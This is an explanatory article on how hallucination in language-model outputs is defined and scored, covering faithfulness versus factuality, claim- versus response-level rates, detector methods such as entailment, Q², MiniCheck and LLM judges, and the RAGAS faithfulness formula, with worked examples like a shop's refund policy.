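# Choosing hallucination metrics, scoring methods and reference sources for retrieval-based answers, summaries, free-form text and agents

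## What does a hallucination score measure, and against what?

A hallucination is output that a language model presents as fact although it contradicts, or lacks support from, the reference it should agree with. That reference can be a document in the prompt, an answer that a person has verified, evidence from the web, the result of a tool call, or other answers from the same model. A hallucination score is a label or number that describes how well an output agrees with its reference. Developers use these scores to choose between models, decide whether a change is safe to release, and monitor systems already in use.

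Whether a reply counts as a hallucination depends on the reference it is checked against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give the example of a model whose prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while one who works on general-knowledge questions might not, because it is true.

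Both researchers are using "hallucination" in an established sense. According to Liu and colleagues, the word first meant a machine translation that had nothing to do with its source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any content that the source document did not support, whether true or false. As models became able to answer from memory, many authors widened it again to cover any fluent statement that is wrong about the world. All of these senses are still in use, so a claim that a technique cuts hallucinations by 40% means little until its author names the reference.

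### The three choices

Anyone who scores hallucination has to choose a property, a scoring method and a reference. The property is what the score should establish about the output, such as that it is true. The method, or scorer, is what produces the label or number. It can be a person with a rubric, a second language model instructed to grade the output (an LLM judge), a smaller model trained only for this job, or a calculation over repeated answers.

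Liu and colleagues define the reference in more detail. They ask an evaluator to state what counts as the true state of affairs, which part of it was available to the model, and which source takes precedence when two disagree (the "conflict policy"). Each claim in an output is then judged true, false or unknown, and the output counts as hallucinated if at least one claim is false.

Their rule counts fewer claims as hallucinations than the definition above, which also covers claims that merely lack support. In one of their examples, a retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country with no real capital, and the model answers with a capital city and a population of two million. Under their rule, the false capital makes the answer a hallucination, but the population alone would not, because it is unknown. A scorer that requires support for every claim would flag the population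 too.

Most scores in practice aim at one of three properties.

**Faithfulness** is whether the text given to the model supports the output. Only that text counts as evidence. Faithfulness is usually called groundedness when a search step found the text, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system searches a collection of documents, adds the results to the prompt and has the model answer from them.

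**Factuality** is whether the output is true of the world, regardless of the text the model was given. Judging this requires an authority outside the model, which Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *HalluLens* can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. For open-ended questions, Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded, dated source, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. The factuality score then measures agreement with that source as it stood on that date.

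**Self-consistency** is how far repeated answers to the same prompt agree in meaning. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that receives two wordings of one question about a company's quarterly profit and answers 3.7 billion dollars to one and 4.1 billion to the other. At least one answer must be wrong, and no outside document is needed to see it. The weakness is just as plain: a model that gives the same wrong figure every time looks perfectly consistent. (Papers on summarisation often write "factual consistency" when they mean faithfulness, which is a different thing.)

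### One question, four answers

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant built on RAG. A customer asks how long the refund period is. The search step finds the staff handbook, which still says 30 days, although the shop has since cut the period to 14.

| Answer | Faithful to the handbook? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | Yes | No |
| "14 days" | No | Yes |
| "60 days" | No | No |
| "I don't know" | No claim to check | No claim to check |

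Three of these answers make a claim about refunds. Scoring for faithfulness marks two of them as hallucinations, and scoring for factuality also marks two, so both would report a hallucination rate of 67%. Only the "60 days" answer gets the same result from both, so two teams could publish the same rate for this assistant and disagree about the other two answers.

The disagreement is useful because the failures need different fixes. The model that answered "30 days" followed its documents, as it should in a RAG system, so the shop needs to fix its handbook. The model that answered "14 days" ignored its documents and happened to be right, but ignoring them would be harmful wherever they are current. "60 days" is either an invention or a misreading. A faithfulness score alone can't distinguish "14 days" from "60 days", and a factuality score alone can't distinguish "30 days" from "60 days".

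Which answer the shop should call a hallucination depends on its conflict policy. In their RAG example, Liu and colleagues let retrieved documents override the model's memory, and under that policy "14 days" is the hallucination. The shop's customers presumably care about the rule in force, and if that rule overrides the handbook, "30 days" is the hallucination instead.

"I don't know" is an abstention. It makes no claim about the refund period, so it can't be unfaithful or false, but it is unhelpful when the handbook contains the answer. Evaluators differ on whether to drop abstentions, penalise them or let them pass, and the choice can change a score considerably. Self-consistency can't be judged from a single row of the table. Measuring it requires asking the assistant the same question several times, and ten replies of "60 days" would score as well as ten of "14 days".

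### Contradicting the source and adding to it

An unfaithful answer can contradict its source, which researchers call an intrinsic error, or add something the source doesn't cover, which they call an extrinsic error. The answer "60 days" is an intrinsic error. If the assistant answers "30 days, and the money goes back to your card", and the handbook never mentions cards, the claim about the card is an extrinsic error, even if the shop does refund to cards.

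The standard wording for intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination comes from the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), which takes its examples from news summaries. In one, the source says the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says 2021. This is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source. Another summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. This is extrinsic because the source never mentions it, though it may be true.

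Other authors draw the line elsewhere, and the differences are large enough to move individual errors from one category to the other.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) sort errors by where the material came from. An intrinsic error misuses material in the document, and an extrinsic error brings in material from elsewhere. One of their systems summarised an article about London's mayoral race and described the candidate Sadiq Khan as a former mayor. They class this as intrinsic because "mayor" and "Khan" both appear in the article. But their only stated objection is that the article does not confirm he had held the office, and under the survey's wording an unconfirmed claim is extrinsic.

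*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) counts an addition as extrinsic only if no accessible source can verify it, except in translation and strict summarisation, where any addition counts. Bang and colleagues instead define an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's *training data*, and an intrinsic one as output that the input contradicts or fails to support. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes extrinsic errors as inconsistent with "training data or reality", two references that can disagree.

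Bang and colleagues accept the odd-looking consequences of using training data as a reference. In one example, a model's training data ends in September 2023, a user asks in late 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics, and the model names Tokyo. The answer is out of date and fails on factuality, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it matches what the model learned. In another example, a document puts the 2024 games on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. This answer is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. The two examples have the same structure as "30 days" and "14 days", with outdated training data in place of the outdated handbook.

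The same detail can get different labels under different definitions. The article about the mayoral race never gave the year of the election, but a model's summary correctly added "2016", as did a journalist's. Maynez and colleagues call this addition a factual extrinsic hallucination. Unless the task was strict summarisation, it is not an extrinsic hallucination under the narrower 2025 definition, because anyone can look up the year. Under a literal reading of Bang and colleagues' definitions, it would be intrinsic, because the input does not support it.

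Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also use these terms loosely. They define an intrinsic error as a contradiction of the source document, but in their example a model is asked a question without a document and names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, which can only contradict the facts. Following an earlier survey, they also count two other failures as faithfulness errors: disobeying an instruction, such as replying in English to a request for an Arabic translation, and faulty reasoning, such as giving 50 as the value of 5 + 5 × 5. A scorer that only checks an answer against a document could miss both. A published "faithfulness" or "extrinsic" rate is therefore hard to use without knowing how the term was defined.

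### What gets the label

Two people can measure the same property with the same method and reference and still report very different rates, because they label different amounts of text. The common units are the whole response, the sentence, the claim (a short statement that can be checked by itself) and the span (consecutive words).

An example from Liu and colleagues shows why the unit of scoring matters. A news article reports that a company had quarterly revenue of 2.1 billion dollars and missed analysts' expectations. The model's summary says in one sentence that the company exceeded expectations with revenue of 2.1 billion. An annotator scoring sentences would mark the whole sentence wrong. One scoring claims would mark the revenue right and the comparison with expectations wrong, and one marking spans would underline only "exceeded analyst expectations". Maynez and colleagues had their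 annotators mark spans, which shows readers where the error is.

The arithmetic can be dramatic. Take ten answers of ten claims each, and let three of the answers contain one bad claim apiece.

- By response, 3 of 10 are bad: 30%.
- By claim, 3 of 100 are bad: 3%.
- By sentence, if each sentence holds two claims, 3 of 50 are bad: 6%.

If ten answers make ten claims each, and three of the answers contain one bad claim each, the claim rate is 3% and the response rate is 30%. Moving all three bad claims into one answer leaves the claim rate at 3% but lowers the response rate to 10%. Adding ten true statements to each of the original answers leaves the response rate at 30% but halves the claim rate to 1.5%, although no reader is any better off.

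A text can also be split into claims in more than one way. "Refunds on online orders take up to 30 days" could be one claim or two, and Liu and colleagues treat the splitting as a design decision that the evaluator should make open to inspection. They add that splitting should preserve hedges, so "X is likely true" must not become "X is true".

Response rates have their own bias, against long answers. If every claim has the same independent chance $p$ of being wrong, a response with $n$ claims contains at least one error with probability

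$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A model that gets 5% of its claims wrong and makes ten claims per answer will make at least one error in 40% of its answers. If its error rate falls to 4% but it makes twelve claims per answer, 39% of its answers will still contain an error. The error rate per claim has fallen by a fifth, but the share of answers with an error has barely changed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

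Switching from scoring claims to scoring whole responses can reverse a ranking. In figures OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025, covering ordinary ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on, the older model o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong and GPT-4o got 12.9% wrong. But 22.0% of o3's responses contained a major incorrect claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. Both gaps are small and deserve little weight.

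The published 22% for o3 counts only responses with a "major" error. With about 7.7 correct claims per response and 12.7% of claims wrong, o3 would have had at least one error of any size in roughly 70% of its responses if errors fell independently. The published figure is probably lower partly because it leaves out minor errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster in a few bad responses. OpenAI kept the "major" threshold when it reported on GPT-5.2, using a grading model with web access to find the errors. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the "response-level hallucination rate" counted any error, in conversations that users had flagged, and the company warned against reading it as the rate in everyday use. The response-level figures for GPT-5.2 and Astra therefore differ both in what counts as an error and in which conversations supplied the prompts, so comparing them reveals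 very little about a trend.

The response rate is closer to what the user experiences when one bad statement can spoil the whole answer, as with a refund policy or a drug dose. The claim rate better measures a model's reliability per statement, provided someone checks for padding.

### How good is the scorer?

The rates above describe a model, but they are only as reliable as the scorer that produced them. Testing the scorer requires running it on outputs that people have already labelled. Plain accuracy, the share of labels the scorer gets right, is a poor measure because hallucinations are often the minority. If 10 outputs in 100 are hallucinated, a scorer that passes everything is 90% accurate but catches none of the hallucinations.

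Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It is the average of two shares, the hallucinated outputs that the scorer catches and the sound outputs that it passes:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{hallucinated and caught}}{\text{all hallucinated}}+\frac{\text{sound and passed}}{\text{all sound}}\right).$$

The scorer that passes everything has a balanced accuracy of (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as flipping a coin. A scorer that catches 8 of the 10 hallucinated outputs and passes 72 of the 90 sound ones gets 80%. Its plain accuracy is also 80%, which is lower than the 90% of the scorer that passes everything. Balanced accuracy doesn't show what share of a scorer's flags are correct. The second scorer raises 26 flags and only 8 are right, so a person who reviews them will spend most of the time on sound answers.

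Many scorers return a number instead of a yes or no, and someone has to pick a cutoff to turn that number into a label. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates a scorer without a cutoff. It is the probability that the scorer gives a random hallucinated output a more suspicious score than a random sound one, with ties counting half. Suppose three hallucinated outputs receive suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three sound ones receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The scorer orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. Chance is again 50%. The same scorer has a balanced accuracy of 67% with a cutoff of 0.5 and 83% with a cutoff of 0.35. A high AUROC means that a good cutoff may exist, but someone still has to find it.

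Both measures depend on which property the human labellers were judging. In the refund example, a flawless faithfulness scorer would flag "14 days" and "60 days" and pass "30 days". Its balanced accuracy would be 100% against faithfulness labels. Against factuality labels, the same scorer would catch one of the two false answers and pass none of the true ones, which gives (50% + 0%) / 2 = 25%, well below chance. A vendor's accuracy figure for a hallucination detector is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a task where people care about a different property.

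### The advice practitioners usually get

Most teams look up their task and copy a recipe rather than work all this out from first principles. Braintrust, which sells software for evaluating AI systems, published a typical set of recipes in June 2026. Its guide, *What are AI hallucination evaluations?*, pairs each task with a property, a method and a reference.

| Task | Property | Method | Reference |
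|---|---|---|---|
| RAG answers | Groundedness and faithfulness | Small trained model or LLM judge | Retrieved documents |
| Summaries | Faithfulness | LLM judge | Source document |
| Free-form text | Self-consistency | Repeated sampling or semantic entropy | None |
| Multi-step agents | Faithfulness to tool outputs, plus factuality of the final answer | LLM judge, with people reviewing a sample | Tool outputs, plus a gold dataset for final answers |

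Semantic entropy, in the third row, groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps and calls tools such as a search engine or a database. A gold dataset is a set of questions or tasks with answers that people have verified.

The recipes seem sensible, and each uses material that a team probably already has. But Braintrust gives no measured error rates for the pairings, so they are best read as advice that still needs testing. The first row would pass the answer "30 days". Elsewhere in the guide, Braintrust acknowledges that a grounded answer can still be wrong when the search step supplies the wrong document, and that production systems often need a factuality check as well, but the RAG row doesn't include one. The free-text row treats disagreement between samples as a sign of guessing,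 so it can't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

The guide lists three ways to fail, including inconsistency with what the model wrote earlier in the same conversation, but the metric its table calls "consistency" compares repeated answers to a single prompt. A support assistant that promises 30 days in its second message and 14 in its fifth could therefore pass every check in the table's first three rows, as long as the retrieved documents contain both figures.

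## How do scorers compare an answer with a text?

When the reference is a text, the scorer has to work out whether that text supports the answer. One sentence from a shop's website is enough to show how differently the available methods do this:

> The sale ends on 14 March and does not include shoes.

If the source text is "The sale ends on 14 March and does not include shoes", a good scorer flags an answer that changes the date to 24 March or leaves out the "not". It passes a correct paraphrase, such as "Shoes aren't part of the sale, which finishes on 14 March".

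### Shared words and similar meanings

The simplest scorers count words. Knowledge-F1 takes the share of the answer's words that also occur in the source (precision, $P$) and the share of the source's words that occur in the answer (recall, $R$), and combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

ROUGE-L applies the same formula to the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Evaluators usually compare the answer with a human-written one, but they can also compare it with a source text.

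| Answer | Right? | Word F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "... 24 March and does not include shoes" | No | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "... 14 March and does include shoes" | No | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Shoes aren't part of the sale, which finishes on 14 March" | Yes | 0.55 | 0.45 |

No overlap cutoff can pass the paraphrase and flag either error. Overlap still helps somewhat, mostly in detecting answers that bring in unrelated material. In *Q²*, Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) labelled replies from two dialogue systems. For one system, the average overlap with the source was 0.43 for consistent replies and 0.30 for inconsistent ones.

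Embedding similarity was meant to fix the problem with paraphrases. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, computes a suspicion score for an answer $r$ as

$$S(r)=1-\max_{d}\cos\big(\phi(r),\phi(d)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding model, $d$ runs over the retrieved documents, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. BERTScore applies the idea word by word, pairing each word with its closest match in the other text. "Finishes" is now close to "ends", which helps the paraphrase. Unfortunately "24 March" is also close to "14 March", and a missing "not" barely moves the numbers for a sentence about a sale and shoes. Both errors would probably pass.

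Sinha tested this on HaluEval, a dataset in which ChatGPT wrote wrong answers that stay on topic. With the cutoff set to catch about 95% of the wrong answers, the embedding score also flagged every correct answer.

A scorer can also rank a wrong answer below a correct one without being able to classify either on its own. Both wrong answers about the sale score below 1, the score for an exact copy of the source, so comparing them with that copy would expose the errors. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) used 889 pairs of news summaries, each pair made up of an original and a version in which a person had inserted one small error. The metrics that most reliably scored the edited version lower tended to be poor at separating sound from unsound summaries across the whole set, where AUROC was only 50–70%. In use, a scorer is given a single answer, with no error-free version to compare it with.

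### Testing for logical support

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For hallucination scoring, the source is the premise and the answer is the hypothesis. The order matters. For example, "I visited Iowa" supports "I visited the United States", but not the other way around.

A long answer has several sentences, and there may be several documents. Sinha's entailment score handles both:

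$$S(r)=1-\min_{j}\max_{d}P(\text{entails}\mid d,r_j).$$

Each sentence $r_j$ gets the score of the document that best supports it, and the answer gets the score of its worst sentence. One false sentence therefore gives the answer a low score even if the other nine are true.

In principle, this catches both errors about the sale and passes the paraphrase, because "does include" contradicts "does not include" no matter how many words the sentences share. Measured results are much worse. On HaluEval, with a cutoff that caught 94% of the wrong answers, Sinha's single entailment model also flagged every correct one. A stronger pair of entailment models caught 93% of the wrong answers but still flagged 57% of the correct ones.

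Sinha calls the HaluEval errors "real" hallucinations, but ChatGPT wrote them on request. RAGTruth is a better test because its errors arose while models were answering ordinary prompts. On RAGTruth, a score that combined embeddings, entailment and word-level similarity wrongly flagged 88% of sound answers. The same combination made no false alarms on a dataset where Sinha created the errors by swapping in answers to other questions. Success on such crude errors is very weak evidence of how well a scorer will handle subtle ones, such as a changed date.

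### Asking both texts the same questions

Honovich and colleagues turned the comparison into a reading test. Their scorer, Q², handles the "24 March" sentence like this:

1. It marks each named entity and noun phrase in the sentence, such as "24 March".
2. A model writes a question to which that phrase is the answer: "When does the sale end?"
3. A second model answers the question from the assistant's sentence. If it doesn't return "24 March", Q² discards the question as faulty.
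4. The second model answers the question again, this time from the source, and should return "14 March".
5. Q² compares the two phrases. Identical phrases score 1. For different ones, an entailment model gives 1 for support and 0 for contradiction, with word overlap as the fallback when it finds neither. A question that the source can't answer scores 0.
6. Q² averages the scores.

The date question scores 0, so the method detects the error, but the sentence may still pass once the scores are averaged. If the questions about "the sale" and "shoes" both score 1, the sentence gets 0.67, which is above the 0.5 cutoff that Honovich and colleagues used in their illustration.

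The missing "not" is harder to detect, because "not" is neither an entity nor a noun phrase, so no question targets it. Detection depends on the answer to another question, such as "What does the sale include?" If the second model finds no answer in the source, Q² catches the error. If it returns "shoes" because that word follows "include", the phrases match and the false sentence gets a full score.

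With the cutoff at 0.5, Q² correctly judged 77% of the labelled dialogue replies, compared with 65% for an entailment model applied to the whole reply. All of its component models date from 2021 or earlier. Newer ones would presumably do better, but the gap in what its questions cover would remain.

### Training a detector

A small model trained on labelled examples can combine the strengths of these methods. Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model* (HHEM) returns a number from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported). Vectara trained the first version on entailment data and then on pairs labelled for factual consistency, including PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. In one of the company's examples, the source is "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" and the output swaps the names. The open 2.1 version gives the output 0.05, even though every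 word matches. Such training should also help the model catch a changed date or a missing "not".

How well a detector works depends on the errors it saw in training. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) used GPT-4 to create difficult ones. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination. For "the sale does not include shoes", these might be "the sale covers only the ground floor" and "the shop sells shoes only on the first floor". GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, and a nearly identical one that leaves out a sentence and so no longer supports the claim. A model trained on both has to check every fact and connect information across sentences.

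Tang and colleagues compared their detector with older methods on ten human-labelled datasets, with about 13,000 checks in total. The costs are in 2024 prices.

| Scorer | Method | Balanced accuracy | Cost of all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | Entailment | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| QAFactEval | Questions and answers | 66.5% | $1.87 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | Trained detector | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | LLM judge | 75.3% | $107 |

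The small detector was nearly as accurate as GPT-4 and cost less than 1/400 as much. Neither was especially accurate, since a balanced accuracy of 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

Lynx (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger detector, built on a 70-billion-parameter model, and it explains its verdicts. Its developers trained it on 2,400 question-answering examples, and GPT-4o had subtly falsified the answers in half of them. Lynx scored 87.4% on their benchmark of 15,000 examples, against 86.5% for GPT-4o. But three of the four datasets on which it beat GPT-4o had also supplied its training examples, and their test errors were made in the same way. On RAGTruth, Lynx scored 80.2%, while the model it was built from scored 83.8% without this training. Only 160 of the 900 RAGTruth answers contained a hallucination, so a detector that passed every answer would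 have scored 82.2%.

A later audit with Lynx had the opposite problem. The audit covered *MAM-AI*, a system that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. According to *MAM-AI* (2026), Lynx caught almost everything, but only 36–57% of its flags were correct, because it also failed answers that were incomplete or declined to respond. The system's developers had GPT-5 re-read each flagged answer and kept only the flags for contradictions and unsupported additions. Patronus AI, which made Lynx, has retired it as a product, according to the company's *Research paper* page.

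### Prompting a judge

An LLM judge needs no training examples. Its prompt contains the source, the answer, a definition of hallucination and a request for a verdict. A current model should catch both "24 March" and "does include", since it can compare the statements directly instead of relying on shared words or noun phrases. In Sinha's HaluEval test, even the small model gpt-4o-mini caught 67% of wrong answers while flagging 7% of sound ones. At the same catch rate, embeddings flagged about 78% of sound answers.

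The prompt determines what the judge counts as an error, and small differences in wording can change the property it measures. Ravi and colleagues tell the judge to fail any answer that contradicts the document or adds to it. *HalluScan* (2026) has the judge check each claim against the supplied context "and general knowledge". An answer like the refund assistant's "14 days", which is true but contradicts the document, should fail under the first prompt but could pass under the second. The second prompt's score would therefore mix faithfulness with factuality.

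*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave its judge five options and counted two as hallucinations: the answer disagrees with the reference, or it is consistent with the reference but says more. That is reasonable for measuring faithfulness. But the paper used almost the same options for general-knowledge questions, where an answer that adds a true detail to the listed correct answers would also count as hallucinated.

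A judge can also report where the error is. The prompt in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) asks for a reason and the shortest exact quotation that contains the first error. In the example with the changed date, the quotation would be "24 March", which a person can check in seconds.

### Splitting the answer into claims

Any of these methods can score a whole answer, a sentence or a single claim. Scoring claims takes four steps. The scorer extracts the claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, checks each against the source, and combines the results. "The sale ends on 24 March and does not include shoes" becomes:

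- The sale ends on 24 March. (unsupported)
- The sale does not include shoes. (supported)

*HalluScan* divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims, which gives 50% here. Tang and colleagues are stricter and pass a sentence only if the source supports every claim in it.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can expose an error that is hard to see in the whole sentence. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a summary of a television discussion says that airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they call beyond their control, "but experts disagree". One of the four claims in that sentence is that experts disagree about the weather, but the expert in the transcript accepted the weather as an excuse and objected only to labour problems.

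Each step can also introduce errors. If the splitter writes "It does not include shoes", the checker has to work out what "it" refers to, and may get this wrong when there are several documents. If the splitter adds the vague claim "The sale has an end date" and the duplicate "Shoes are not in the sale", both of which the source supports, the share of supported claims rises from 50% to 75% although the assistant's sentence hasn't changed. Under the strict rule, sound answers with many claims are more likely to fail by mistake. If a checker passes 95% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it passes a sound sentence with four claims 81% of the time and a sound answer with thirty claims only 21% of the time.

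Splitting sentences didn't help much when Tang and colleagues measured it, which is less surprising given these problems. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while its cost doubled to $212. MiniCheck's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 73.3%, and some of the other detectors improved while others got worse. Rewriting claims so they made sense on their own changed 11% to 57% of them, depending on the dataset, but didn't improve any scorer. Tang and colleagues suspect that models can often guess the missing context from the document.

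These results are about splitting single sentences, most of which held two to four claims, so they don't show that a judge can score a page-long answer all at once. Splitting also shows the user which statement failed, and it is still useful when the scorer has to search for evidence, because a vague claim makes a poor search query.

### How well do the scores match the labels?

Kulkarni and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these methods. They tested six kinds of metric: word overlap, embedding similarity, trained evaluators from a suite called UniEval, Q², classifiers (a dialogue detector called Critic and an LLM judge), and a combination of five of the individual scores. They call the judge GPT-4, but the model was gpt-4o-mini.

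Kulkarni and colleagues checked whether the metrics were right by running them on existing labeled responses: three sets of dialogue replies annotated by people, and the dialogue and question-answering parts of HaluEval. They also studied how the metrics behave across models by generating new responses to two other datasets with 37 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, using five ways of sampling text. These new responses had no human labels.

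The results below are weighted F1 scores. They use the F1 formula given above, with precision and recall now describing the scorer's labels. Each result is the average of the F1 for hallucinated responses and the F1 for sound ones, weighted by how common each type is.

| Scorer | CMU-DoG | Topical-Chat | Wizard of Wikipedia | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
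| LLM judge | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Combination | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| BERTScore against the source | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Q² | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| UniEval consistency | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The judge has the best average and no very low score on any dataset, but its lead over the combination is tiny, and Q² easily beats it on HaluEval's questions. Critic's scores show that a trained detector can do much worse on a different dataset. It scored 0.83 on replies from Wizard of Wikipedia but 0.49 on HaluEval's dialogues, probably because the researchers who built it had also built a dialogue dataset by correcting Wizard of Wikipedia replies, so the first test resembled data they had already worked with.

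Several of the scores that look respectable are misleading. On CMU-DoG, UniEval's consistency score labelled 2,949 of 2,950 replies as hallucinations and still got a weighted F1 of 0.75, because about 83% of the replies were hallucinations. Kulkarni and colleagues chose each cutoff to maximise weighted F1, and when a score carried little information about which replies were hallucinations, the best cutoff flagged almost every reply.

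The scores also hide how much better the judge was. On Topical-Chat, the judge got 0.71, while three scorers that flagged all but one of the 3,805 replies got 0.74. But the published label counts and accuracies imply that the judge's balanced accuracy was about 76%, compared with 50% for flagging everything. Critic's score of 0.74 also corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 50%.

Correlations between the metrics were mostly weak, and on the human-annotated dialogue sets UniEval's consistency score had a moderate negative correlation with the judge. Among the 37 models, the judge's results improved with model size, while BERTScore against the source sometimes got worse. The Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low BERTScores but good scores from Critic and the judge. A developer comparing two models could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the metric.

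Kulkarni and colleagues did not test summarisation, and they used old models such as OPT, Llama 2 and 3, and early Gemma. Their study is good evidence against trusting overlap, similarity or a narrow detector without checking it on the task, but weak evidence of how accurate a judge is now.

### Newer judges, cost and speed

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison, on different datasets, in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. They tested gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model, against five "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted label instead of writing text. On 2,675 RAGTruth responses, gpt-6-sol and the decision model pplx tied at a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. Another decision model, gpt-6-luna, reached only 64.0%, so a new model is not necessarily an accurate scorer.

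Although they tied, gpt-6-sol and pplx make nearly opposite errors. Gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of hallucinated responses but flagged 28.8% of sound ones, while pplx missed 31.5% and flagged 3.2%. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 answers contained a hallucination, gpt-6-sol would catch 94 and raise 259 false alarms, while pplx would catch about 68 and raise 29. A hospital might accept the extra false alarms, but a shop with one person reviewing flagged replies probably wouldn't.

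Checking all 2,675 responses cost $10.97 with gpt-6-sol, at an average of 2.0 seconds per call, and $0.09 with pplx, at 0.34 seconds. Liu, Xue and colleagues also passed pplx's least confident cases to a second decision model, which raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, still at a few per cent of gpt-6-sol's cost. They used the same test data to choose what share of cases to pass on, but repeating the choice on separate data lowered balanced accuracy by at most half a point. Confidence was less helpful with gpt-6-sol, because its reported confidence was at least 90% for 69% of its mistakes.

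Splitting an answer into claims multiplies the number of comparisons, whichever method is used. Tang and colleagues cite biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 claims each. Checking every claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography, which is practical with a small detector but slow with a large judge.

The methods also need labelled data at different stages. Word overlap and embeddings need it to set a cutoff. A trained detector needs thousands of labelled examples for training, although a stronger model can write many of them. GPT models wrote 14,000 of MiniCheck's 35,000. A judge can start without labelled data, but it takes some human labels to find out which mistakes it makes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* identifies a severe shortage of benchmarks with long retrieved texts, so the accuracy figures above may not hold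 for such texts. The human labels should therefore come from documents as long as the ones in use.

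## In retrieval-augmented generation, can the retrieved documents stand in for the truth?

All of these methods compare the answer with a reference text. In a RAG system, most teams use the documents that the search step returned, largely because the system already has them and can log them with each answer. Nobody has to write or verify a correct answer, and every live request has a reference, even when nobody foresaw the question.

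The documents can also be the right authority. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. The answer differs between plans and changes over time, so the company's policy is better evidence than anything a model learned in training. A reviewer can also check each claim by reading only the retrieved text.

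Retrieved documents can stand in for the truth only if they are correct, contain the answer and agree with each other. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* treats factual errors in question answering as a kind of unfaithfulness, but only "assuming accurate context", an assumption that is often unsafe in live systems.

### The RAGAS formula

Es, James and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known faithfulness score for RAG in *Ragas*. They designed it for teams without verified answers and describe their scores as "proxies for correctness".

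RAGAS splits the answer into claims, and a language model then gives a short explanation and a yes or no on whether the retrieved context supports each one. As in *HalluScan*, the score is the supported share:

$$F=\frac{|V|}{|S|},$$

where $S$ is the set of claims and $V$ is the set of supported ones. If the refund assistant replies "30 days, and the money goes back to your card", and the handbook only covers the period, $F$ is 1/2. The true answer "14 days" scores 0. "I don't know" makes no claims, so its score is undefined.

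Es and colleagues tested the RAGAS score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages covering events more recent than ChatGPT's training data. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once with the page's introduction in the prompt and once without it. The RAGAS score agreed with human annotators on which answer was more faithful 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT was simply asked to rate each answer from 0 to 10. This was an easy test because one answer in each pair was written without the page, so the result is little evidence that a score of 0.86 on a single answer is accurate.

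### What faithfulness misses

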